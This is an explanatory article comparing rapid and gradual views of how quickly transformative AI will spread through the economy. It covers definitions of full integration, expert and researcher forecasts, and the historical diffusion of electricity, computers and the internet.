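# How fast transformative AI will spread through society: the rapid and gradual views

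## What do the rapid and gradual views disagree about?

Artificial intelligence diffuses through society as people, firms and governments adopt it and reorganise their work around it. Earlier technologies with similarly broad uses, such as electricity and the computer, took decades to change how economies ran, and researchers disagree about whether AI will take as long. On the gradual view, even very capable AI will take decades to reshape the economy, because people, organisations and laws adapt slowly. On the rapid view, AI that can do most human jobs will reshape the economy within a few years of arriving, because it can do much of the adapting itself.

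The dispute has become pressing as AI has grown more capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a model by the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts public models at up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. These results don't measure how soon a hospital or an insurer will work differently because of AI.

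### From invention to diffusion

Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy used the term for AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system could be AGI for years before it became transformative, and the two sides disagree about how long that gap would last.

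A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in this class in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they don't mean the word to play down AI.

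Their essay divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises. If a technology is disruptive enough, its diffusion may require new company structures, social norms and laws. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example in which a language model is the invention and a code editor with built-in AI is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and the eventual adaptation is "extreme personalization", which presumably means software custom-made for each person.

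The stages also feed back into one another. In *Lab vs. Life* (Second Thoughts, 2025), Steve Newman makes this central to the gradual view. He argues that developers learn what to fix from real use, so invention has to wait for adoption as well as the other way round.

A product can also be released without diffusing. OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT in 2024. Almost a year later, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A count of people who have access to a product, or even of people who have tried it, therefore needs to be paired with a measure of intensity of use. This is how much adopters use the technology, for example the share of work hours in which they use it.

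### Arrival, improvement and spread

Talk of "AI timelines" tends to run together when capable AI will arrive, how fast it will then improve, and how fast the capabilities it has will change the economy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate these as the capability, takeoff and diffusion cruxes. (Language models wrote most of the text of their report, for the research organisation RAND, and the researchers directed and checked it.)

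The capability question depends largely on whether developers can reach AGI by giving present methods more computing power and data, or will need new ideas. The takeoff question is about what happens after AI reaches human level, but writers define takeoff differently. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), measured it as the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, with "fast" meaning minutes to days. Paul Christiano, in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), measured it by economic growth and called takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. Christiano's measure therefore includes diffusion, because AI must be widely used before it can double the economy's output. Even his "slow" takeoff implies growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the gradual view predicts.

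The rapid and gradual views are answers to the diffusion question, which is how long an existing capability takes to affect output, employment and daily life. An answer to that question does not settle when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and note that both could be right. They call people who accept fast technical progress but expect slow economic change "economic skeptics". AI can also improve quickly without spreading quickly. If it sped up AI research inside a few companies while the rest of the economy carried on as before, outsiders would see little of the progress until the companies chose to release something.

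### Who holds which view

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known proponents of the gradual view. They expect transformative effects "on the timescale of decades", which they offer as a median outcome without attaching probabilities. Their reasons concern safety, reliability, habits and institutions, and they say the argument holds even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast. So when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and some of them warmed to the normal-technology view, Narayanan and Kapoor called the reaction strange. They wrote that people should not adopt the view because of a weak model or abandon it because of a breakthrough. That is consistent with their argument, but it means that news about capabilities can do little to test the thesis, and most of the testing has to come from evidence about how people use AI.

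Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, takes nearly the opposite view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He argues that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is risky and new staff take months to learn the job. An AI with human abilities could read a firm's files in minutes, and the firm could copy one that had already proved itself. Patel concludes that if firms are not buying AI labour on the scale that they hire people, the models cannot yet do the work.

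Patel borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argues that AGI will be able to join an economy at once, as skilled and enterprising immigrants do. In the discussion under *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), Byrnes adds that AGI "is not labor automation, it's something entirely new", and that economists who reason from past machines are therefore using the wrong cases. Sarma and colleagues cite *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, for the related idea that very capable systems could adapt to an organisation, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own deployment.

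*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors, appeared in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, and the world to change radically soon afterwards. The team's rapid view applies once AI passes a threshold. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, the team places that threshold at "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen each moved their median date for strong AGI back by two to four years. Second Thoughts also relayed the team's estimate that events were running about 65 percent as fast as forecast.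 These revisions concern when strong AGI will arrive, and the team still expected very rapid change once it existed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the two views. He told Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that what models can do is growing exponentially, and that their spread through the economy follows on a second fast exponential. He called the spread "fast, but not infinitely fast". A start-up can take up a coding tool months before a large food distributor does, because the distributor has to get it past lawyers and security staff, and its leaders have to explain the expense to managers two levels down. Amodei sells AI, so his claim that the spread is fast calls for some caution. But he also has a financial reason to take its limits seriously, because Anthropic must order computing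 capacity a year or two ahead, and he says that misjudging the growth of demand by a single year could bankrupt it.

| | When they expect very capable AI | How fast they expect it to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not soon; no date | Over decades |
| Patel | In a decade or two (as of December 2025) | Very quickly, and more easily than firms now hire people |
| Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 (as of November 2025) | Gradually before strong AGI, very rapidly after it |
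| Amodei | Probably in one to three years; 90 percent within ten (as of February 2026) | One or two years, at most five, from the capability to trillions of dollars in revenue |

Patel expects AGI fairly late but very fast diffusion once it arrives, which helps separate the question of when AGI will come from the question of how fast it will spread. The two questions are not wholly independent, though. Patel thinks uptake is slow because AI still lacks capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor think slow uptake also holds capabilities back, because some can only be developed through use in the world. An office that has bought an AI system and barely uses it is evidence for either account.

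Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a stable middle position exists. They argue that the two camps hold different causal pictures of how technology changes society, and that anyone who mixes the two risks contradiction. Amodei's view seems to avoid this problem because it relies on the rapid camp's picture, in which a compelling enough product leads organisations to adopt it, and adds time for procurement, drug approval and similar processes.

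In *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Teddy Tawil divides the debate differently, sorting opinion about jobs into three loose camps. The alarmed, Amodei among them, expect AI to substitute for a large part of white-collar labour over roughly a decade. The patient, who include Narayanan and Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu, expect AI to displace and assist workers over several decades or longer. The excited expect it to create more work for people than it removes. The alarmed disagree with the patient about how fast AI will progress and how high the barriers to adoption are, and with the excited about how many new jobs will appear and how soon.

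The grouping suits a debate about employment, but it doesn't separate views about capability from views about diffusion. Tawil's patient camp points to gaps in capability, reliability and adoption, so Tawil cites Patel's point that present models do not learn on the job as support for it. But Patel expects a model that did learn on the job to spread about as fast as anyone in the debate predicts.

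### What both sides accept

The statement in Asterisk grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for firm disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Each side then conceded something substantial in print. The *AI 2027* team accepts that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, though they add that it might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. When AI takes over one part of a process, another part becomes the bottleneck and people move to other tasks. Industries hand over work slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build the infrastructure and workflows around them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all", and their framework would have failed.

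That second concession seems to conflict with the claim that effects will come slowly however fast methods improve. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of strong AGI reconciles the two. They regard it as a joint property of a system and its environment, which no company can produce in a laboratory by training larger models. It would need a long feedback loop with the real world, so a system that had it would already have gone through much of the slow process of diffusion. If they are wrong, and a laboratory can build strong AGI before releasing it, the agreed statement offers little support for the gradual view. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI will spread is therefore about what kind of AI there will be.

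The two sides shared some predictions about the years through 2029. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on nearly all standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems developers use to compare models. But none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They expected early 2029 to look much like 2025. Strong AGI would probably not have arrived, people would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

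Both sides also hold that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, that its diffusion through the economy is generally good, and that governments need staff who can track it. They disagree about how large the gap is between scoring well on a benchmark and doing useful work. *AI 2027* holds that developers will probably fix failures like the flight to Paris within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

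## What would it mean for AI to be fully integrated, and when do forecasters expect it?

"Full integration" could mean that everyone can use AI, that most work involves it, or that it has changed how fast the economy grows. These might happen decades apart, so a predicted date means little unless the forecaster says which one it refers to.

### Six possible end states

Access is the easiest end state to reach. A reasonable threshold is that nine in ten adults can open a capable AI system at a price they can afford. Because AI is software, a company can come close to this threshold on the day it releases a free product. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people still need time to change their habits and learn the product's risks.

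Widespread use is hard to define, but a fair threshold would be more than half of adults and more than half of firms using AI every week. Estimates of adoption depend heavily on what is counted. According to TechInformed, a Federal Reserve staff note compared surveys from late 2025 in which about 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used it, and firms employing 78 percent of the labour force had adopted it.

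Intensity of use is a still more demanding measure, with a threshold of AI assisting in more than half of all work hours. Someone who asks a chatbot one question each Monday is a weekly user but adds only minutes to this total.

A firm can use AI for many hours and still keep its old departments, job descriptions and approval steps. By a majority standard, reorganisation would be complete once firms producing more than half of output had redesigned their main processes around AI. This is the hardest end state to measure, because someone has to judge what counts as a redesign.

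Automation goes further, requiring AI to complete more than half of all tasks, weighted by economic value, without a person. Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff, used a similar weighting in a 2023 forecast. According to the review *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by value, and AI that can do all of them. Integration has to be measured by the jobs AI actually does, which would match the jobs it can do, the subject of Davidson's forecast, only if every employer switched at once.

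The hardest end state to reach is unprecedented economic growth. One threshold comes from Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes a companion condition that an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. Output must grow by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year to double in T years, which is about 9 percent for eight years, 19 percent for four, 41 percent for two and 100 percent for one. At 3 percent a year, roughly the world's recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

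Christiano's test can class a takeoff as fast even if growth has been speeding up for two years. Suppose growth runs at 3 percent for many years and then rises to 10, 30 and 100 percent in successive years. Over the four years before the 100 percent year, output grows by only about 52 percent (1.03 × 1.03 × 1.10 × 1.30 ≈ 1.52), which is less than a doubling, so the test would class this takeoff as fast. The order of the doublings doesn't matter for marking an end state, however, so a four-year doubling can serve as the threshold on its own.

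*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes another growth-based definition, from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. She defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere that was profitable. From a baseline of 3 percent a year, growth would rise to 30 percent, enough to double output in under three years. Because the definition assumes diffusion rather than requiring it, a program could qualify before any firm had bought it.

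The essay that quotes Cotra argues that world output is overrated as a measure of AI. One reason to agree is that output may respond late. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities can have consequences before deployment is widespread. Growth figures would not reveal those consequences in advance.

### An imagined country

Suppose a country has 100 million adults, of whom 60 million work 40 hours a week. All figures here are invented. Of the adults, 95 million have access to a capable AI system and 70 million use one every week. At work, 36 million people use AI for an average of six hours a week. AI therefore assists with 216 million of the 2.4 billion hours worked each week, or 9 percent.

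| End state | Threshold | The imagined country | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 90 percent of adults can use a capable system | 95 percent | Yes |
| Use | More than half of adults, and of firms, use AI weekly | 70 percent of adults, 60 percent of firms | Yes |
| Intensity | AI assists in more than half of work hours | 9 percent | No |
| Reorganisation | Redesigned firms produce more than half of output | 5 percent | No |
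| Automation | AI completes more than half of tasks, by value, without people | 2 percent | No |
| Growth | Output doubles in four years | 2.5 percent a year, doubling in 28 years | No |

A minister could say that this country had integrated AI, an economist could say that it had barely started, and both could cite accurate figures. The choice of measure also affects how fast AI appears to spread from then on. If, ten years later, 85 million adults used AI each week and it assisted in 45 percent of work hours, the number of users would have risen by about a fifth, while the share of work hours assisted by AI would have risen fivefold.

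### Amodei's ladder for software

Milestones can lie just as far apart within a single occupation. In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei described a ladder for software engineering:

1. AI writes 90 percent of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of the lines.
3. AI does 90 percent of engineers' tasks from start to finish.
4. AI does all of the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

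In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. In the interview he said this had come true at Anthropic and for many people using its models, but that listeners had mistaken it for a prediction that 90 percent of engineers would no longer be needed. He now calls the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion".

If an engineer spends 30 percent of the week writing code, an AI that wrote every line instantly would free at most 30 percent of the week. The engineer would still have to set up computing environments, test features and write memos, which is why Amodei counts whole tasks separately from lines of code.

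The last step, a 90 percent fall in demand for software engineers, depends on customers as well as on AI. If AI makes each engineer ten times as productive, demand for engineers falls by 90 percent only if customers want the same amount of software as before, and doesn't fall at all if they want ten times as much. Amodei thinks engineers could move on to higher-level work, such as managing the AI systems, even after AI can do all of today's tasks, but he still expects the 90 percent fall eventually.

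Patel pressed the point about lines of code by comparing AI with compilers, which translate what engineers write into instructions a machine can run and, by one way of counting, already write all software. Patel also saw no surge of new software that would suggest a large gain in productivity. Amodei agreed that the milestones are very different but said the industry was moving through them "super fast". An AI company's share of machine-written code is therefore weak evidence of how far AI has changed even its own engineering, let alone other firms' work.

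### Can integration ever be complete?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the automation threshold will stay fixed. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that once people automate a task, its cost and value tend to drop sharply compared with human labour. People then concentrate on tasks that machines can't yet do, including some that don't exist today. If AGI means AI that can do all economically valuable tasks, each round of automation changes which tasks those are and moves the threshold further away.

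The effect can be large when tasks are weighted by value. Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for 50 of every 100 dollars people spend. The price of those tasks then falls by 90 percent, and people buy three times as much of them. People now spend 15 dollars on the automated tasks and still spend 50 on the rest, so the automated share of spending has dropped from 50 percent to 23 percent, even though AI is doing more work than before.

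Forecasters can avoid this by fixing the list of tasks at a particular date. Integration can then be complete, but its completion may be a poor guide to whether people still work. Today's rich countries, for example, have automated most of the work people did in 1800, when most people farmed, yet most of their adults have jobs.

The argument also assumes that people will keep finding valuable tasks that AI can't do better and more cheaply. The strong AGI that the *AI 2027* team expects would learn new tasks at least as quickly as people do, so automation could keep up as people invented new tasks. Some jobs might still survive because customers want a human to do them.

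### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Sarma and colleagues observe that most forecasting methods predict when AI will gain capabilities, and fewer predict deployment or its effects on society. One well-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), can look like an exception. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047. It gave the same chance of full automation of labour by 2116, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

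The 69-year gap is not a forecast of how long AI will take to spread. Both questions contain the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and by the definition the researchers saw, full automation arrives when machines "could be built" to do every occupation, whether or not anyone builds or buys them. Sarma and colleagues write that the later date "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If that were correct, the survey would strongly support the gradual view, but their reading conflicts with the wording of the questions. Elsewhere in their report, they use the gap as an example of how the framing of a question changes the answers.

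The gap is still odd. Jobs are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the explanation. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, researchers had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made automation seem harder.

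An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), also suggested that some respondents might have thought full automation required adoption, "contrary to the question wording". The published version drops this suggestion. If some respondents misread the question, the 2116 date includes some time for adoption, but nobody can tell how much.

There are other reasons not to rely on the survey's exact years. Researchers asked to name the year when machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The two headline dates had been 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey, so they moved by 13 and 48 years in a single year. The 2023 answers are now best treated as a record of what AI researchers, surveyed when ChatGPT was less than a year old, thought could be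 built.

### What a panel of experts expects

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025 and uses it to ask experts directly about AI adoption. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-authored, describes a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

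The median expert expected generative AI to assist in 18 percent of US work hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10 percent. The typical expert also saw a 75 percent chance that the figure would be at least 9 percent, which is well above the 2025 level. But even 18 percent would be far short of full integration if that means AI assisting in a majority of work hours.

Panelists saw a baseline of 2 percent of work hours, but a later revision of the underlying study put the figure at about 4.1 percent for November 2024. The panel's median forecast for 2025, quoted on the prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, was 4 percent, so AI use had probably reached that level before the panel forecast it. With the correct baseline, panelists might also have given higher figures for 2030. They expected 8 percent in 2027, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save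 time at work?* (2026) reports 6.3 percent for the second quarter of 2026. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will be about 12 percent at the end of 2030. To reach 18 percent, it has to keep growing at roughly the same compound rate as it has so far.

Forecasts for particular uses of AI differ just as much in the degree of integration they imply. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel expected driverless vehicles to provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. The median forecast for adults using AI daily for companionship or emotional support was 15 percent by 2030, up from 6 percent, and 30 percent by 2040. The experts disagreed more about medicine. A quarter thought that drugs discovered with AI would earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter thought the share would be below 10 percent.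 Across the questions, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Experts in LEAP predicted what share of panelists would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to the world in 2030, and their average answer was 23 percent. The original report described this as a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a figure that has been widely quoted. The institute corrected its wording after the difference was pointed out in a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An expected share of votes is not the probability of an event. If all the experts were sure that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", they would also be sure that most of the panel would not.

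The panel returned to the long-term outlook in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median expected year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

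Fixing the standard at 2025 keeps it from rising as professionals improve. But the cost condition lets a system qualify even if it is far too expensive for most employers. A firm has little reason to replace an employee with an AI that costs five times as much, unless it is also much better or faster. The 2050 date therefore refers to when such a system can be bought, and wide use could come years later.

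The panel's forecasts of AI capability may prove too low. In the same survey, experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the best model's result on METR's task-length measure at the end of 2026, using a required success rate of 80 percent instead of 50. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts still think AI's importance by 2040 will most likely be comparable to that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity, but they now give more weight to a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture.

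Few experts who expect very capable AI also expect explosive economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 14 percent chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a highly competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for US economic growth in 2050 was 3.5 percent a year, a rate at which output doubles in about 20 years.

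LEAP's experts were more optimistic in the summer of 2026, but still far from Christiano's threshold. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the institute reports a median forecast of 5 percent growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, which would double output in about 14 years. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would reach at least 10 percent, enough to double output in about seven years.

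Some of the economists attributed their low growth forecasts to slow diffusion, noting that productivity gains came decades after electricity, cars and personal computers spread. Others pointed to shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations, trade wars and political instability. Some of these economists could therefore expect firms to adopt AI quickly and still expect the economy to grow at about its usual pace.

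## How long did earlier general-purpose technologies take to spread?

Electricity and the computer spread slowly. How useful they are as a guide to AI depends on what people counted when they tracked each technology and which year they counted from.

### The S-shaped curve

When economists plot the share of possible users who have adopted a technology, they often get an S-shaped curve. The share creeps up at first, then climbs quickly, and levels off when few possible users are left. Zvi Griliches fitted such curves in the 1950s to the spread of hybrid corn among farmers in the American Midwest, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo recount in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

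s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted by year t, t0 is the year in which the share reaches one half, and k sets the speed of adoption. The share grows at a rate of k × s × (1 − s), so growth is slow both early on, when there are few adopters to learn from, and late, when few possible users have yet to adopt.

The share reaches 10 percent when e^(−k(t − t0)) equals 9, ln 9 / k years before the midpoint. It reaches 90 percent the same number of years after the midpoint. The climb from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes 2 ln 9 / k years, or about 4.4/k, which is 29 years with k = 0.15 and about 9 with k = 0.5. Getting from 1 to 10 percent takes another 2.4/k years, which is 16 years in the slower case and 5 in the faster one.

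Learning from other adopters is one possible explanation for the S-shaped adoption curve. Another is that firms differ in size and skill, so those with the most to gain may adopt first while the rest wait for the technology to get cheaper. Either process can produce the same curve, so a curve that fits the data well doesn't explain why a technology spread at the speed it did.

The curve also leaves out intensity of use. A factory with one electric motor and a factory with five hundred both count as adopters. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006), Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Emilie Rovito found that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve when the measure includes how heavily adopters use them.

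### How factories went electric

By 1882 Thomas Edison had a practical electric lamp and a power station in New York. Factories probably began to drive machines with electric motors in 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in US factories in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, half around 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. A logistic curve through the 1899 and 1929 figures has a growth rate (k) of about 0.14 per year, which implies 31 years from 10 to 90 percent. That span excludes the years before 1899, when factories had probably already been using motors for 16 years.

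In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this record to make sense of the computer. He pointed out that 1900 was about as far from Edison's lamp as 1990 was from the first memory chips and microprocessors. In 1900, electric motors drove about 5 percent of factory machinery. Only 3 percent of homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please. An observer at the time could easily have concluded that electricity was a disappointment.

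Most of the gain depended on changing how factories worked. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned metal shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

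The first factory owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a large motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside was arranged as before. Owners also could not save much on power, because energy was usually only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. Even "group drive", a later system with a separate motor for each cluster of machines, typically cut coal use by only 20 to 25 percent, which by Devine's figures saved less than 1 percent of total costs.

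"Unit drive" gave each machine its own motor. It usually cost somewhat more to install, since every motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest load. But owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the others. They could also run cranes where the shafts had hung and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The reports came from satisfied customers, not controlled comparisons, but the gains they described were many times larger than any saving on coal.

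Most factories still waited to adopt unit drive. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay mainly to the cost of scrapping plants that still worked. Electricity also became much cheaper in real terms only from about 1914 to 1917, as regional utilities grew, and companies did not build large numbers of new factories around unit drive until the investment boom of the 1920s made it possible. Some owners never switched, and one shoe factory in Maine ran its machines from electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

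US manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1 percent a year in the three decades before 1919 and by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Factories were thus about half electrified, by the usual count, before most of the benefit arrived. That count does not distinguish motors that turned old line shafts from motors built into machines.

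David and Wright think electricity was only part of the reason productivity surged. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. David and Wright think the productivity surge was so large because this change coincided with the new factories. If they are right, the timing of the surge depended partly on a war and immigration law, so the delay of about four decades after Edison's lamp is an imprecise measure of how long electricity needed to raise productivity.

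### Steam, the computer and the internet

Steam seems to have spread more slowly still, though the record is thinner. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) dates James Watt's engine to 1769. By Devine's count, steam engines provided about 80 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in US factories around 1900. That was 131 years later, but we can't calculate k without knowing when steam passed 10 or 50 percent. Steam engines also remained in use after the electric motor arrived, and in 1909 they still made up 71 percent of US manufacturers' capacity for generating their own electricity.

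*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports survey data showing that 25 percent of employed Americans used a computer at work in 1984, 37 percent in 1989, 46 percent in 1993 and 56 percent in 2003. If every worker would eventually use one, a logistic curve through the first and last figures takes 62 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. But many jobs at the time had little need for a computer. If the ceiling was 60 percent of workers, the curve takes only 28 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of that ceiling, and it fits the 1989 and 1993 figures much better.

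So even with two decades of data, the choice of ceiling more than halves the estimate. Forecasters have much less data early in a technology's life, when a fast curve with a low ceiling can look almost the same as a slower curve with a high one.

The productivity gains took longer to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation that became known as Solow's paradox. In *Computer and Dynamo* (1989), David replied that the same had been true of dynamos in 1900. Output per hour in US private business then grew by about 2.5 percent a year from 1995 to 1998, up from 1.5 percent in the first half of the decade.

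This rise supported David's comparison, which had given a reason to expect it in advance. But the boost from computers was shorter. Growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, whereas David and Wright see the 1920s as the start of a high-growth era that lasted into the 1970s.

The internet spread through workplaces faster than the computer had. The share of employed Americans using it at work rose from 16 percent in 1997 to 26 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2001, although the jump in the last year may partly reflect a change in the survey. Use at work reached 42 percent six years after the internet opened to commerce in 1995 and ten years after the World Wide Web launched in 1991. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) dates the internet's invention to 1983, which would make it eighteen years. The internet also had an advantage over electricity,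 because it could run on computers and telephone lines that many offices already had.

### How long technologies took to reach other countries

Most of these figures come from the United States, which tends to adopt early. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides the best-known international estimates. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology, on average, 45 years after its invention.

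Their records include the tonnage of steamships, the number of cars and electricity output. Since many of the records begin long after a technology was first used, Comin and Hobijn inferred its arrival date from the shape of each curve. In their model, use of a technology grows very fast just after it arrives and then settles towards a steady pace. If growth is slowing more sharply in one country than in another, after adjusting for income, the technology probably reached that country later. They used US data to set the general shape of each technology's curve, then estimated how much later it began in every other country.

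Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft put the average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country at 47 years, but the lags varied widely, with a median of 35 years and a standard deviation of 39. For steam and motor ships, the estimated adoption dates were 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. On average, the lag shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This pattern was almost the same before and after 1950, so adoption began speeding up long before digital technology.

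The individual dates are less reliable than the broad pattern. In almost a third of cases, the method estimated that a country adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented, and Comin and Hobijn discarded those results. Even a correct date shows only when a technology arrived, not how many people went on to use it or how much they used it.

For 25 technologies in 139 countries, Comin and Mestieri made separate estimates of when each technology arrived and how intensively it was used. The table shows some of their averages, with intensity converted from logarithms into a percentage of the average for 17 mostly Western rich countries.

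| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use (rich countries = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75 |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 years | 72 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47 |

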